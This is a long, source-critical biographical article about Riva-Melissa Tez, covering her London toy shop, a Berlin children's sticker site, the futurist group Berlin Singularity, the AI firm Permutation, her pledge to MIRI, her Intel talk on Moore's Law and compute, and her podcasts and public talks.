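# Riva-Melissa Tez: career in technology investment and artificial intelligence

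## Education, first businesses and futurist groups in London and Berlin

Riva-Melissa Tez is an entrepreneur, writer and investor. She started a toy shop in London, then moved to Berlin to build a children's website. She later went to San Francisco, where she co-founded Permutation, an artificial intelligence (AI) firm, and subsequently worked at Intel. Most of the public record of her early career consists of short biographies on the websites of organisations she joined and conferences where she spoke, plus a few friendly interviews with a local London site. Subjects usually supply the facts for such biographies, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

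The people Tez met in Berlin and California constantly used the following terms. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human lifespan and abilities; Ross (2019), in *Transhumanism*, calls it a movement that "advocates radical human technological enhancement". The singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes very hard to predict. The two ideas often appear together, and *Turned Off by Trump and Clinton*, a 2016 election blog post from Scientific American, introduces both. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend.

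### Philosophy and a toy shop

Tez recalled in West London Living's *My West London Life* that she moved to London at 18. She studied philosophy at University College London (UCL), and had just started there when she met Tom Russell, who lived above his grandfather's former shop, then empty, on Westbourne Grove in Notting Hill. During the 2009 Notting Hill Carnival, they used the shop to sell masks, sweets and toys to children. They enjoyed it enough to write a business plan, and opened R.S. Currie & Co as a full toy shop just before Christmas that year.

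An early joint interview with West London Living gives more detail about the shop. R.S. Currie was a partner of Russell's great-grandfather, and a sports car showroom of that name occupied the site from the early 1900s until 1979. Russell and Tez used family photographs to restore the shop to its old appearance. They sold creative and educational toys, pranks, sweets and a £950 teddy bear modelled on the designer Karl Lagerfeld, but no computer games. They planned to expand into the rest of their 1,200 square feet with an indoor "secret house" for parties and a children's club. According to Tez, the party venue and the club were both running by 2011.

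StyleNest's *R.S. Currie*, an undated shopping profile, describes the party room behind a concealed door but names only Russell as founder. The profile may well have been written after Tez left. The joint interview, in which both talk about drawing up the plan and fitting out the shop, is much better evidence of who started it.

She left the business in 2011, according to the speaker biography in NEXT Conference's *Riva-Melissa Tez*. According to me.sh's *Riva-Melissa Tez*, a profile on a site that compiles information about people from around the web, she founded it at 19 and ran it for seven years. Two years is the figure that fits, because seven years from Christmas 2009 would run to the end of 2016, long after she had moved to Berlin and then to California.

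Sources disagree about which degree Tez earned at UCL. The Lifeboat Foundation's advisory board entry, *Riva-Melissa Tez, M.Phil*, lists a Master of Philosophy awarded in 2011, while the me.sh profile lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy. The me.sh profile is wrong about the toy shop and would deserve little trust on its own, but the dates support it here. Tez had recently begun university when she met Russell, they were selling masks together by August 2009, and she graduated in 2011. This fits a three-year English bachelor's degree starting in autumn 2008. A master's degree in 2011 would require an earlier first degree, and her own account leaves no time for one. The bachelor's degree is therefore much more likely, though only a record from UCL could settle the question. Danielle Newnham's notes for the podcast episode *Riva Tez on Genius, Mania and The Impact of Cancel Culture* say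 that Tez studied philosophy at UCL and started the shop while at university, but they don't name the degree.

### The sticker site and the Berlin business schools

Tez told West London Living that she left retail because "it's hard to play with ideas when you have massive overheads." She went to Berlin for a change of scenery and took a computer programming course, hoping it would help her build and adapt business ideas. One small idea from the course was a creative website for children. She had no plan to turn it into a company until, back in London, she asked a question about coding at an event at Google. The speaker asked what she was working on, and she described the idea. The next day, she said, she received many emails from potential investors and brand representatives. She returned to Berlin and took the proposal to an American called Daniel, who ran a digital agency there and became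 her co-founder.

The site appears under two names. In the NEXT Conference biography it is Scrappd, a "stickerbook" website and app. Book publishers, museums and galleries would provide empty digital books, and children would fill them with cultural stickers, make collages, and swap stickers they had designed themselves. Scrappd was then in private beta, open only to invited testers, and the company planned to launch it publicly in May 2013. In the West London Living interview it is StickStar, a social network where children "collect, swap and share images", which Tez compared to a mixture of Pinterest, Tumblr and an encyclopedia. The Lifeboat Foundation also uses the name StickStar.

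Scrappd and StickStar are almost certainly one product. Both are Berlin-based sites where children collect and trade pictures in digital scrapbooks, and it would be odd for Tez to have launched two such sites in quick succession. Scrappd looks like the earlier name. The NEXT text must predate May 2013, while the StickStar interview, dated 15 July with no year, describes her managing a whole team in Berlin and is most likely from 2013. Nobody involved seems to have announced a change of name, so the order rests on those dates. It is also unclear how the venture ended, but in a second interview, probably from 2015, she spoke of the platform in the past tense. Children from the toy shop had advised her on it informally, and she still emailed them and called them on Skype.

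The NEXT Conference entry introduces Tez as co-founder and partner of Permutation Ventures, the later San Francisco firm, but then describes Scrappd as "forthcoming". Someone evidently added a new opening to an old biography. Tez was not running an AI investment fund in early 2013, although the combined text suggests that she was.

The NEXT biography is headed "Goldman Sachs, Deputy CEO", but its text does not mention Goldman Sachs or a job at any bank. Neither Newnham's notes nor AI Council's *Riva-Melissa Tez*, a conference biography from her Intel period, mentions the post, which a speaker would be unlikely to leave out. Only me.sh repeats the title, stating that she "serves as Deputy CEO" there while also giving Intel as her current employer. The me.sh profile also echoes the NEXT biography's wording about human behaviour and technology, so it probably drew on that biography and cannot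 be treated as independent confirmation. The title is most likely a mistake on the conference website, perhaps a label that belonged to another speaker.

Her teaching is better documented. While building the sticker site, she lectured in Berlin at an institution that the biographies call DAB or DAB University. According to NEXT Conference, she taught Digital Brand Engagement "from its origins into the future". She also taught at HTW Berlin, the Hochschule für Technik und Wirtschaft, a university of applied sciences in technology and business. *Riva Melissa Tez*, a member profile from Founders Pledge, a charity through which company founders commit part of their personal proceeds to good causes, describes both as business schools where she "held teaching positions". None of the biographies gives her subject at HTW or how long she stayed. AI Council later listed HTW alongside Stanford and Oxford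 as universities where she had "lectured", but according to Founders Pledge she taught at the German schools and only presented at the other two.

### Berlin Singularity

Alongside the start-up and the teaching, Tez founded Berlin Singularity. She said in the second interview in West London Living's *My West London Life* that it began as a philosophy and technology discussion group in her living room. The older part of the NEXT biography, written before May 2013, gives the group's aims as debating "future tech themes" and promoting "philanthrotech" ideas, presumably technology for charitable ends.

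The Lifeboat Foundation describes a larger programme for the group, with the purpose of bringing transhumanist, futurist and "NBIC" discussions to Europe through projects and events with schools, universities and start-ups. NBIC stands for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, four fields that futurists of the period expected to merge. It is hard to judge how much of this programme took place, because the description includes no attendance figures or list of events. The Europe-wide outreach project could be the same living-room discussion group, described in promotional terms.

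Berlin Singularity led to some paid work. In announcing her appointment, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2015) reported that Tez had "spun out a consultancy group" from Berlin Singularity to help early-stage biotech companies find funding. The Lifeboat Foundation instead calls her a consultant at Kardashev Communications, a firm with a team in Berlin and consultants in the United States. Kardashev helped American technology companies enter the European market, especially Germany, through media, events, campaigns and fundraising. The two descriptions may refer to one business, since both involve fundraising and a similar kind of client. But IEET credits her with starting a biotech funding service, while the Lifeboat Foundation describes her as a consultant at what sounds mostly like a public relations agency. The first West London Living interview says she chairs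 "a Futurist Technology PR group", which partly fits both accounts.

### Advisory and honorary roles

The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with existential risks from new technology, put Tez on its advisory board at about this time. Her entry there is undated, but it describes her as "previously" a lecturer at DAB, where she was still teaching at the time of the first interview, and it doesn't mention her San Francisco work. Late 2013 or 2014 is a reasonable guess. The entry lists her businesses, her degree and some links, but not what she advised the foundation about or how often.

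IEET made her an affiliate scholar on 8 June 2015, introducing her as an "entrepreneur, writer, philosopher, and life extension activist". The institute publishes and hosts debate on the social effects of new technology. Its management described it as a non-profit educational organisation that endorses no party or candidate, in a note above Stolyarov's *Why Transhumanists Should Not Endorse the Two Party System* (2015). The announcement of her appointment listed no duties, salary or research project, and the title seems to have been an honour for someone already active in the field. IEET also mentioned her talks and columns, and credited her with winning LinkedIn's first European hackathon, a timed software-building contest for teams.

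IEET also called her a strategic adviser to the "Transhumanist Political Party". Several countries had such parties, but Tez was living in San Francisco by then, so this was presumably the American one. The writer Zoltan Istvan founded it on 7 October 2014 and used it to run for president in 2016. The party wanted science, health and technology at the centre of American politics. On its preserved website, Istvan sets out a twenty-point platform that would classify ageing as a disease, introduce a universal basic income and defend people's right to alter their own bodies. The third point is government policy against existential risk, with AI listed first, followed by plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war. Tez's part in any of this is unknown. Istvan thanks the party's advisers without naming them, and the site preserves the platform as it stood in November 2016, well over a year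 after IEET mentioned her role.

The fourth tie was to *The Longevity Cookbook*, on which IEET wrote that she was working alongside the musician Steve Aoki and Maria Konovalenko, a doctoral student in the biology of ageing. The book was to combine recipes and lifestyle advice with the research behind them. On the crowdfunding page, *Longevity Cookbook*, Konovalenko (2015) promised to spend 70% of the money on a computer-aided review of hundreds of scientific articles and the rest on producing the book, which was due by summer 2016. By 16 June 2015 the campaign had raised $51,767 from 503 backers. Konovalenko explained in Vice's *What to Eat If You Want to Live Forever* that the larger aim was to "buy time" until medicine could extend life indefinitely, and to win attention for a field short of money. The science was at an early stage, and she could so far recommend only two ingredients, olive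 oil and avocado.

Tez does not appear on the campaign's team, which consisted of Konovalenko, Aoki, the chemist Anna Kozlova and the postdoctoral researcher Mark McCormick. IEET published its announcement while the campaign was still running, so she may have joined late or helped with publicity. But IEET's one sentence is weak evidence that she was an author of the book.

### From philosophy to AI

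IEET and Tez give similar accounts of how she came to AI. IEET says that while she was running the children's platform in Germany, her training in philosophy led her to think about what technology would mean for future generations. She then organised discussions and later raised money for biotech companies. Tez put more weight on learning how things get built. She told West London Living that philosophy "really became alive for me" only once she knew more about engineering, "because it added a pragmatic element". After starting Berlin Singularity, she spent her spare time studying new technologies, "especially biotech and artificial intelligence", and she first moved to San Francisco to work with investors there.

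Both accounts are retrospective, dating from about 2015, and probably make her path look more direct than it was. The earlier biographies contain little about AI. The Scrappd-era text in the NEXT entry never mentions it, and the Lifeboat Foundation biography covers it only by implication, under NBIC. Even IEET's June 2015 announcement refers to "transformative" and "emerging" technologies but specifies only biotech and life extension. Tez mentions AI by name in the second West London Living interview, dated 7 August and probably from 2015, where she lists it with psychology, epistemology, sociology and neuroscience as "frameworks upon which everything else depends". Asked where she would be in five years, she said she hoped to be working on the sequel to a children's science fiction book and advancing scientific discovery, whether through AI, by amplifying human intelligence, or by "rewiring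 the education system".

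## Permutation and the pledge to AI safety research

Tez turned her interest in AI into a business when she co-founded Permutation in San Francisco. Her Founders Pledge member profile gives the fullest account of the firm and lists her as co-founder and chief executive. It describes Permutation as "a San Francisco based database platform and development studio" specialising in new AI-related technologies, whereas later biographies describe it as an investment fund. The profile is undated, and because it is self-description, it is much better evidence of the firm's aims than of its achievements.

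### The database and the residency programme

Permutation first used its database, together with its own knowledge of the industry, "to scout for talent and opportunities" where a new company might succeed. The profile doesn't describe the database's contents, but they presumably included records of people and companies working in AI. The firm would then develop "the next generation of AI companies" through an entrepreneur-in-residence programme.

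An entrepreneur in residence joins an investment firm or research institute for a period while working out what business to start next. The host typically offers contacts and advice, and hopes for a stake in the resulting business. Fortune (2017) described an informal version in an article on Jocelyn Goldfein, a former engineering leader at VMware and Facebook. In 2014 Goldfein began investing her own money in start-ups as a "DIY" residency, a way to meet founders, learn and find an idea for a company. She found that she preferred working with many teams at once, and instead of starting a company she joined Zetta Venture Partners, a fund for AI software companies, as a partner.

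SRI's *Wes Madrigal* describes the outcome that Permutation presumably hoped for. Madrigal was an entrepreneur in residence at SRI, a Californian research institute, which then spun out Kurve, a company that automatically prepares data for AI analysis. Madrigal became its chief executive. Permutation may have had similar successes, but the Founders Pledge profile names no residents or companies that came out of the programme. It also leaves out how long people stayed, whether the firm paid them, and how much of a new company it expected to own.

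### How a studio differs from a fund

A studio helps create companies, while an early-stage fund buys shares in companies that other people have already started. Despite its name, AI Fund describes itself as a venture studio, and its *Portfolio* sets out the model. It joins each new business as "a minor co-founder", before there is much of a company to invest in, and provides technical and strategic expertise, help with recruiting, and funding.

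Air Street, an AI investment firm run by Nathan Benaich, is a typical early-stage fund that invests mainly in start-ups at the seed stage. Fortune (2020) reported that its new fund would make 20 to 25 investments averaging about $700,000 each, which comes to between $14 million and $17.5 million. A fund of this kind needs that money at the outset, usually from outside investors, but it can spread the risk over many companies. A studio can begin with less capital, but it has to put far more work into each company and can take on only a few.

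Benaich told Fortune that general investors could not properly assess very young AI companies, because the business models were new and nobody had yet settled what success looked like. He also said that many of these investors did not fully understand the latest technology. If he was right, a good database of who was doing what in AI would give a firm an advantage, whether it was recruiting founders or choosing companies to back. This may be why Permutation kept the database in its description of itself after it had stopped mentioning the studio.

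### From incubator to Permutation Ventures

The earliest dated description that seems to fit the firm is from 2016. *The Internet of Women*, a collection of stories about women in technology by Anid, Cantileno and colleagues, due out that September, includes "a young British woman" who moved to Silicon Valley to launch an AI "platform and incubator". The publisher's flyer doesn't name her, but she is probably Tez, given her nationality, the move and the unusual pairing of a platform with an incubator. An incubator gives very young businesses advice and support, often with office space. The term overlaps a good deal with "studio", the main difference being that founders usually bring their own idea to an incubator.

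The newer opening of the NEXT Conference biography describes Permutation Ventures as "a database platform and investment fund" for "impact-driven early-stage AI companies". "Impact-driven" normally means that a company seeks some social benefit as well as profit. The opening no longer mentions the residency programme, and it changes Tez's title from chief executive to partner, the usual title for senior people at investment funds.

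The Founders Pledge profile and the NEXT biography are undated, so the order of their two descriptions is inferred from the 2016 flyer and Microsoft's *I Chose STEM* (2019), a recorded event that lists Tez as co-founder of Permutation Ventures. If the flyer does refer to her, the firm was presenting itself as an incubator in 2016 and had taken a fund's name by 2019. Permutation may have changed its business completely, or it may have intended to run both an incubator and a fund from the start and stressed whichever suited the audience.

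The Microsoft panel was called "Building a company and failing fast". The other speakers were Lauren Washington, co-founder of Fundr; Miki Heller, a vice president at the satellite company Astranis; and Rian Buckley, founder of Fitcode. "Failing fast" is a start-up slogan for testing ideas quickly and dropping the bad ones, so the title is not evidence that Permutation had failed. Tez's listing as a co-founder also doesn't prove that she was still running the firm, because people remain co-founders after they leave.

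Tez was no longer involved with the fund by the time she was at Intel. AI Council wrote that she had "previously" co-founded "an AI focused venture fund based in San Francisco", but did not name it or say whether it had closed or continued without her.

### Founding date, partners and money

Two commercial investor databases, Fundable's *Permutation* and Superscout, date the firm to 2014. Both use the phrase "catalyzing bold and purposeful innovation", which reads like the firm's own publicity, so they probably copied from that publicity or from a shared source. The year may have come from the same place.

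There is some reason to doubt the 2014 date. When IEET introduced Tez in June 2015, it described her work in San Francisco as being "with investors funding transformative technologies", which is a strange way to describe someone who had been running her own AI company for a year. The 2016 flyer also presents the launch as fairly recent. Perhaps Tez and her partners registered a company in 2014 and did little with it at first, or perhaps she began working with investors that year and the firm later dated its founding to then. A launch in 2015 or 2016 fits the dated descriptions better, but a company registration could easily prove that wrong.

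Permutation's other founders and the amount of money it raised are unknown. Founders Pledge, NEXT Conference, Microsoft and AI Council all credit Tez with co-founding the firm, which implies at least one partner, but none of them names anyone else. Superscout states that the firm has not disclosed its fund size, its team or the number of companies it has backed. Superscout also says that Permutation specialises in "later-stage" companies, the opposite of what the firm said about itself, so its entry is unreliable on anything beyond the missing figures.

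Only one investment appears under Permutation's name, and it may have been made by a different firm. *Permutation Ventures*, from another investor database, Pipeseed, records a $4 million round on 10 September 2024 for Blocksense, a company in Sofia, Bulgaria. Blocksense works on oracles, which supply blockchain programs with outside data such as prices. Pipeseed lists Permutation as the lead investor but does not give its share of the round. A lead investor normally negotiates the terms and often puts in the largest sum. The other investors included a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a well-known Silicon Valley firm.

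This would be a surprising deal for Tez's fund. The databases record no other investment for at least five years before it, the deal had no obvious connection with AI, and it was in a country that none of her biographies mentions. Fundable and Pipeseed both describe Permutation as an AI investor but list its fields as blockchain, decentralised finance (financial services that run on blockchains without a bank) and information technology, the same categories that Pipeseed gives Blocksense. Each database's software apparently derived these fields from this single deal and placed them beside an older description of an AI fund.

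The web addresses differ too. Fundable gives permutation.co, while ONE's *Permutation Ventures*, an entry in a Spanish government directory of start-ups, describes an AI fund in San Francisco at permutationventures.com. It is more likely that two investors with similar names were merged by mistake into one record, which would explain both the addresses and the sudden interest in Bulgarian blockchain software. But firms do sometimes own two addresses, and one of Tez's former partners may have kept the fund going and moved it into cryptocurrency. A statement from Blocksense naming the people behind its investor would settle the question, but neither database cites one.

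Without Blocksense, Tez's firm has no recorded investments. It may still have made some, since small funds often keep their early deals private. Public sources are not enough to judge how Permutation performed or to say confidently whether it still operates. The 2024 deal is the only dated sign of activity after the Microsoft panel.

### The pledge to MIRI

In her Founders Pledge profile, Tez wrote that it is "important that founders think long-term, beyond themselves and their own businesses", and that she was therefore using the charity to contribute to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), "which focuses on research for AI safety".

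Founders Pledge members promise to share part of the proceeds from selling their own stake in their company, usually when a larger company buys it or when it lists on a stock exchange. A founder who had pledged 5% and later received $2 million would owe $100,000. Many start-ups close without a sale, in which case the founder would owe nothing.

Tez's wording, that she is "using Founders Pledge to contribute", could describe a gift already under way or one that depended on a future sale. The profile gives no percentage, amount or date of payment, and there is no report of anyone buying Permutation, so quite possibly MIRI never received anything through the pledge. The firm's move into investing makes this harder to judge, because partners in a fund mostly earn a share of the profits on its investments and seldom sell the fund itself. The profile was written when Permutation was a studio and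 doesn't cover how the pledge would apply to a fund.

The pledge is also Tez's only documented link to MIRI. According to the institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. The founders first wanted to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to what is now called the alignment problem. It also co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI, robotics and similar subjects.

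Tez's choice of MIRI as a beneficiary shows that she supported its work, but not that she worked there or sat on its board. None of her biographies lists either role. Her own group, Berlin Singularity, was a separate organisation, although MIRI was formerly called the Singularity Institute.

She must have chosen MIRI after it changed its name, since she uses the new one. She most likely did so between 2015 and 2018, while Permutation was still a studio. MIRI was then working mainly on the mathematical foundations of alignment and holding workshops for researchers from other fields. In 2017 it also began trying more engineering-heavy approaches. Funding that research was compatible with building AI companies, and Tez evidently saw no conflict between the two. MIRI has since lost confidence that such research will succeed in time and moved much of its effort into public communication and policy,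 arguing that all AI development should stop until the alignment problem is solved. Her pledge predates that change, so it isn't evidence that she supports a halt.

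## Intel, published writing and public talks

After Permutation, Tez joined Intel as senior director for strategic technology initiatives, probably in 2019 or 2020. Microsoft listed her as co-founder of Permutation Ventures for a 2019 panel, and a talk she gave under her Intel title most likely dates from about 2020. She could have joined Intel earlier if she had already left Permutation by the time of the panel.

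The date she left Intel is harder to establish. Doha Debates' *Riva Tez Explains How Technology Can Unlock a Better Future* (2024), a short video from a Qatari discussion programme, introduces her only as a "technologist". This is weak evidence that she had left by then, because people who speak for themselves often leave out their employer.

Her duties are also unclear. A senior director at a company of Intel's size normally ranks below a vice president and runs a team or a group of projects, and "strategic initiatives" tends to mean work that cuts across departments or looks beyond current products. AI Council's biography lists her personal interests as "investments, policy changes and tools to unlock innovation". These may overlap with her work at Intel, but they are poor evidence that she invested the company's money or shaped its AI policy.

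### "Leveraging Compute" and Moore's Law

The only specific work that can be tied to Tez's time at Intel is *Leveraging Compute*, a conference talk about compute, the processing power available to train and run AI systems. She set out to explain what Moore's Law means for people who work in software, and how data science and machine learning help to keep it going. Only a three-sentence abstract seems to be online, and it doesn't answer either question. The field has fairly standard answers to both, though Tez may have given different ones.

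Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. Most of these components are transistors, the tiny switches that carry out a chip's calculations. Chipmakers turned this trend, known as Moore's Law, into a target and met it mainly by making transistors smaller. Doubling every two years multiplies the number of components by 2 to the power of t/2 after t years, which is a factor of about 190 million over the 55 years Tez planned to cover.

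Forecasts of computing power depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. The futurist David Wood used a popular 18-month version of Moore's law in 33rd Square's *David Wood Anticipates 2025* (2014), a preview of a London conference where Tez was also due to speak. Seven doublings by 2025 would increase computing power 128-fold, which Wood suggested could mean devices five times more powerful, five times cheaper and five times smaller (5 × 5 × 5 = 125). Doubling every two years would bring only about a 38-fold increase over the same ten and a half years.

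For decades, old programs ran faster on new chips without any work from software developers, because smaller transistors switched faster and used less power. That mostly stopped in the mid-2000s, when chips could not run much faster without overheating. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on each chip, but they increasingly used them to do many calculations at once, which sped up a program only if its developer could split up the work.

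Machine learning splits easily into calculations that can run at the same time. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, and running it consists mostly of multiplying and adding them, with many of the multiplications independent of one another. To train it, a computer repeatedly feeds in examples, measures the error in each output and slightly adjusts the numbers to reduce it. This takes far more computing than using the finished network. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI Can Keep Accelerating After Moore's Law* (2017), Reza Zadeh, a Stanford adjunct professor who ran an AI start-up, said that computing power was "a bottleneck right now for machine learning". The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and The Virtuous Cycle of Compute*, an invited talk at the SC17 supercomputing conference that November, treats computing power as one of three ingredients, along with huge amounts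 of data and better algorithms.

Horace He's *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations* gives a sense of the scale. A floating point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and a trillion trillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. A chip that did a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 32 years to finish. Ten thousand of them could do it in 28 hours, but only if none ever sat idle waiting for data. In practice they often do, and reducing that waste is a large part of the job for engineers like He, who worked at Meta on compilers, the programs that turn a developer's code into instructions for a chip.

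The abstract ends with "a future of software and hardware design interaction". Number precision is a good example of this interaction. Scientific programs traditionally stored each number in 32 or 64 bits. Machine learning researchers found that neural networks work nearly as well with 16 bits or fewer, and chip designers responded with smaller circuits that use less energy to process these shorter numbers. Researchers could then train larger networks on the new chips. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article for the chip company NVIDIA, Merritt reports that Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, said each new processor now needs fresh design ideas, whereas a generation ago engineers could rely on the physics of smaller, faster chips.

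This has also led to more specialised hardware. Determined AI's *Determined Podcast Series Dave Patterson* traces a move from general-purpose processors to graphics processors (GPUs), and then to a "Cambrian explosion" of newer designs. A specialised chip takes years to design, and if researchers switch to a different kind of algorithm in the meantime, it may be fast at computations that are no longer needed.

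Machine learning can help chipmakers in return, which is presumably what Tez meant by its contribution to "Moore's Law continuation". Engineers use it to search for good arrangements of components on a chip and to spot manufacturing defects.

People disagreed about whether Moore's Law still held. Patterson, a Turing Award winner, talked about its end, and Merritt's article refers to a "post-Moore's law era". The disagreement was partly about definitions. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising long after the automatic gains in speed had faded, so people who defined the law by transistor count could reasonably say it still held, even though others expected it to deliver faster programs and said it had ended. Commercial interests also played a part, since Intel had built its reputation on making transistors smaller and NVIDIA on the design of its GPUs. As an Intel employee, Tez could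 hardly have avoided taking the company's side, and her abstract assumes that the law can continue.

The best estimate for the talk's date is 2020, because the abstract is about Moore's Law and its "55 years" most naturally count from Moore's observation in 1965. A dated programme or recording could still move that by a year or two. AI Council's website now lists the same abstract under "2026 Talks", with Tez still at Intel. Counting from 1971, when Intel released its first microprocessor, would also give 2026. However, a copy was already online by April 2024 on the website of Data Council, apparently the same conference under an earlier name, so the talk can't have been new in 2026 and the label is no evidence that Tez still works at Intel.

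### Essays and lectures on funding technology

Most of Tez's known essays and lectures date from around 2014, when she was moving from Berlin to San Francisco. Little is known about them beyond their titles, which IEET listed when it appointed her in June 2015.

Her essay "The Future Doesn't Care About Your Start-Up" appeared in *Anticipating 2025*, a book of forecasts that came out of the London conference. She spoke at the conference in March 2014 on "The three obstacles that prevent emerging technologies from fulfilling their potential". IEET also lists a talk for Birkbeck, a university in London, titled "Obstacles Faced by Emerging Technologies". This may well be the same talk, since the titles are so similar.

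In the conference programme, 33rd Square lists her as co-founder of Kardashev Communications, not just a consultant there. This makes it much more likely that Kardashev is the consultancy she started out of Berlin Singularity.

Her three obstacles and the argument of her essay are unknown. *anticipating 2025 part one* (Diana, 2015) summarises the book's opening chapters and names Tez among more than twenty contributors, including the philosopher David Pearce and Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future. Wood's chapter listed five obstacles: the core engineering, design and integration, the surrounding infrastructure and business environment, law and regulation, and people's mindset. Wood thought mindset was the hardest, and called for "culture engineering" to change which technologies people find desirable. There is no evidence that Tez's three obstacles were a shorter version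 of this list.

Another of the opening chapters described three kinds of business that might exist in 2025. One was the "community venture", which would hold itself to high social and environmental standards while making a profit. It resembles the "impact-driven" companies that Permutation later said it wanted to back, but the idea was common in these circles, so Tez may not have taken it from the book.

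Her other known essay, "Finance: An Industry Based on Psychology", was a response to the 2014 Stanford Institutional Investor Forum. Institutional investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, supply much of the money that venture capital funds invest.

The remaining lectures on IEET's list are about investment and start-ups:

- "Investing from First-Principles", for Yale, with a subtitle about the need for "Systematic Game-Changers"
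- "Funding Emerging Technologies", for Oxford
- "Start-Ups to Advance Humanity", for Stanford
- "Investing in the Future: Turning Theory into Business Practice", for the 2014 Effective Altruism Summit

IEET does not specify whether her talks "for" universities were guest lectures on courses, student society events or something else. Six of the seven essay and lecture titles mention start-ups, finance or investment, and none mentions AI. This fits the other evidence that AI became prominent in her work only after 2015.

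The summit is the most interesting of these venues because of her pledge to MIRI. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its members had already concluded that reducing existential risk, including the risk from advanced AI, was among the best uses of both, and they knew MIRI well. Tez was therefore in contact with people who cared about AI safety by 2014, probably before she made the pledge. She may have learned about MIRI at the summit, although her futurist friends in Berlin could just as easily have told her about it.

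In 2015 IEET called Tez a regular columnist for The European Magazine and a contributor to i-D, a British fashion and culture magazine, but named no articles. AI Council later credited her with published work "for Microsoft and The Economist". That could mean a signed article, a contribution to a report or sponsored content, so it does not show that she was a journalist at The Economist.

IEET describes Tez as "a 2014 Apple Spokesperson on Philosophy and Emerging Technology". A spokesperson normally speaks on a company's behalf, but nothing else suggests that she ever worked for Apple. The description most likely refers to a talk she gave at an Apple event.

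### Interviews about Silicon Valley's choice of problems

Two undated podcasts are a little more informative about what Tez thought of the technology industry. Mission Daily's hundredth episode, *An Interview with Riva-Melissa Tez*, introduced her as a "philosopher, writer and venture capitalist", so she probably recorded it while she was at Permutation. The host, Chad, asked her how she got into venture capital and whether Silicon Valley has a "problem" problem.

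Going by the published timings, business took up a fairly small part of the conversation. A segment called "Philosophia" runs for almost fifteen minutes, compared with less than five for venture capital, four for the "problem" problem and two and a half for "AI, tech, and love". They also discussed Euripides, the Odyssey and Isaac Asimov. The show notes mention Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which are about a society in which very powerful machines look after people. The notes list topics but don't record her opinions of either author or of AI.

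The phrase "'problem' problem" probably refers to a complaint from the other podcast, Problems Sighted. The summary of its episode *Riva Tez* listed several faults in Silicon Valley, including "companies that aim to solve problems that aren't really problems" and a culture that encourages them. It also mentioned research scientists who have to work with inadequate design software, and included a planned discussion of how to speed up science. A second listing added AI, machine learning and venture capital to the topics. The summary is the host's, so the wording may not be Tez's, but the complaint would suit someone who lectured on how to fund difficult technologies.

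There is a reasonable case for the complaint. A venture fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years. An app can find customers in months, while a new drug or material can take most of that decade to reach the market, so investors have good reason to prefer the app even if the drug would matter more. But people are bad at predicting which products will turn out to be trivial. Companies developed GPUs largely to make video games look better, and GPUs became the main hardware for training neural networks. An investor who had dismissed games as trivial would have missed one of the most important inputs to modern AI.

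### The Doha Debates clip

Tez also discussed the purpose of technology in a two-minute clip that Doha Debates published on 28 December 2024. According to the programme's summary, she argues that people should "stop glamorizing meaningless productivity", embrace meritocracy and use technology to build better societies. The clip comes from a town hall called "Global order: Which principles should shape our future?" She was not one of the three listed panellists, so she presumably spoke as an invited guest or from the audience.

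Her first two points are somewhat in tension. Meritocracy means giving people positions and rewards according to ability and achievement, and employers often judge achievement by output. If much of that output is meaningless, a meritocracy that rewards it will promote the wrong people. Tez could answer that real merit lies in solving problems that matter, which would fit her complaint in the podcast. But someone would then have to decide which problems matter, and the summary doesn't include her view on who that should be.

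The clip is her last confirmed public activity, though the town hall may have taken place some time before the programme published it. Her current employer is unknown, and no statement by her on AI risk or regulation from 2025 or 2026 has been confirmed.
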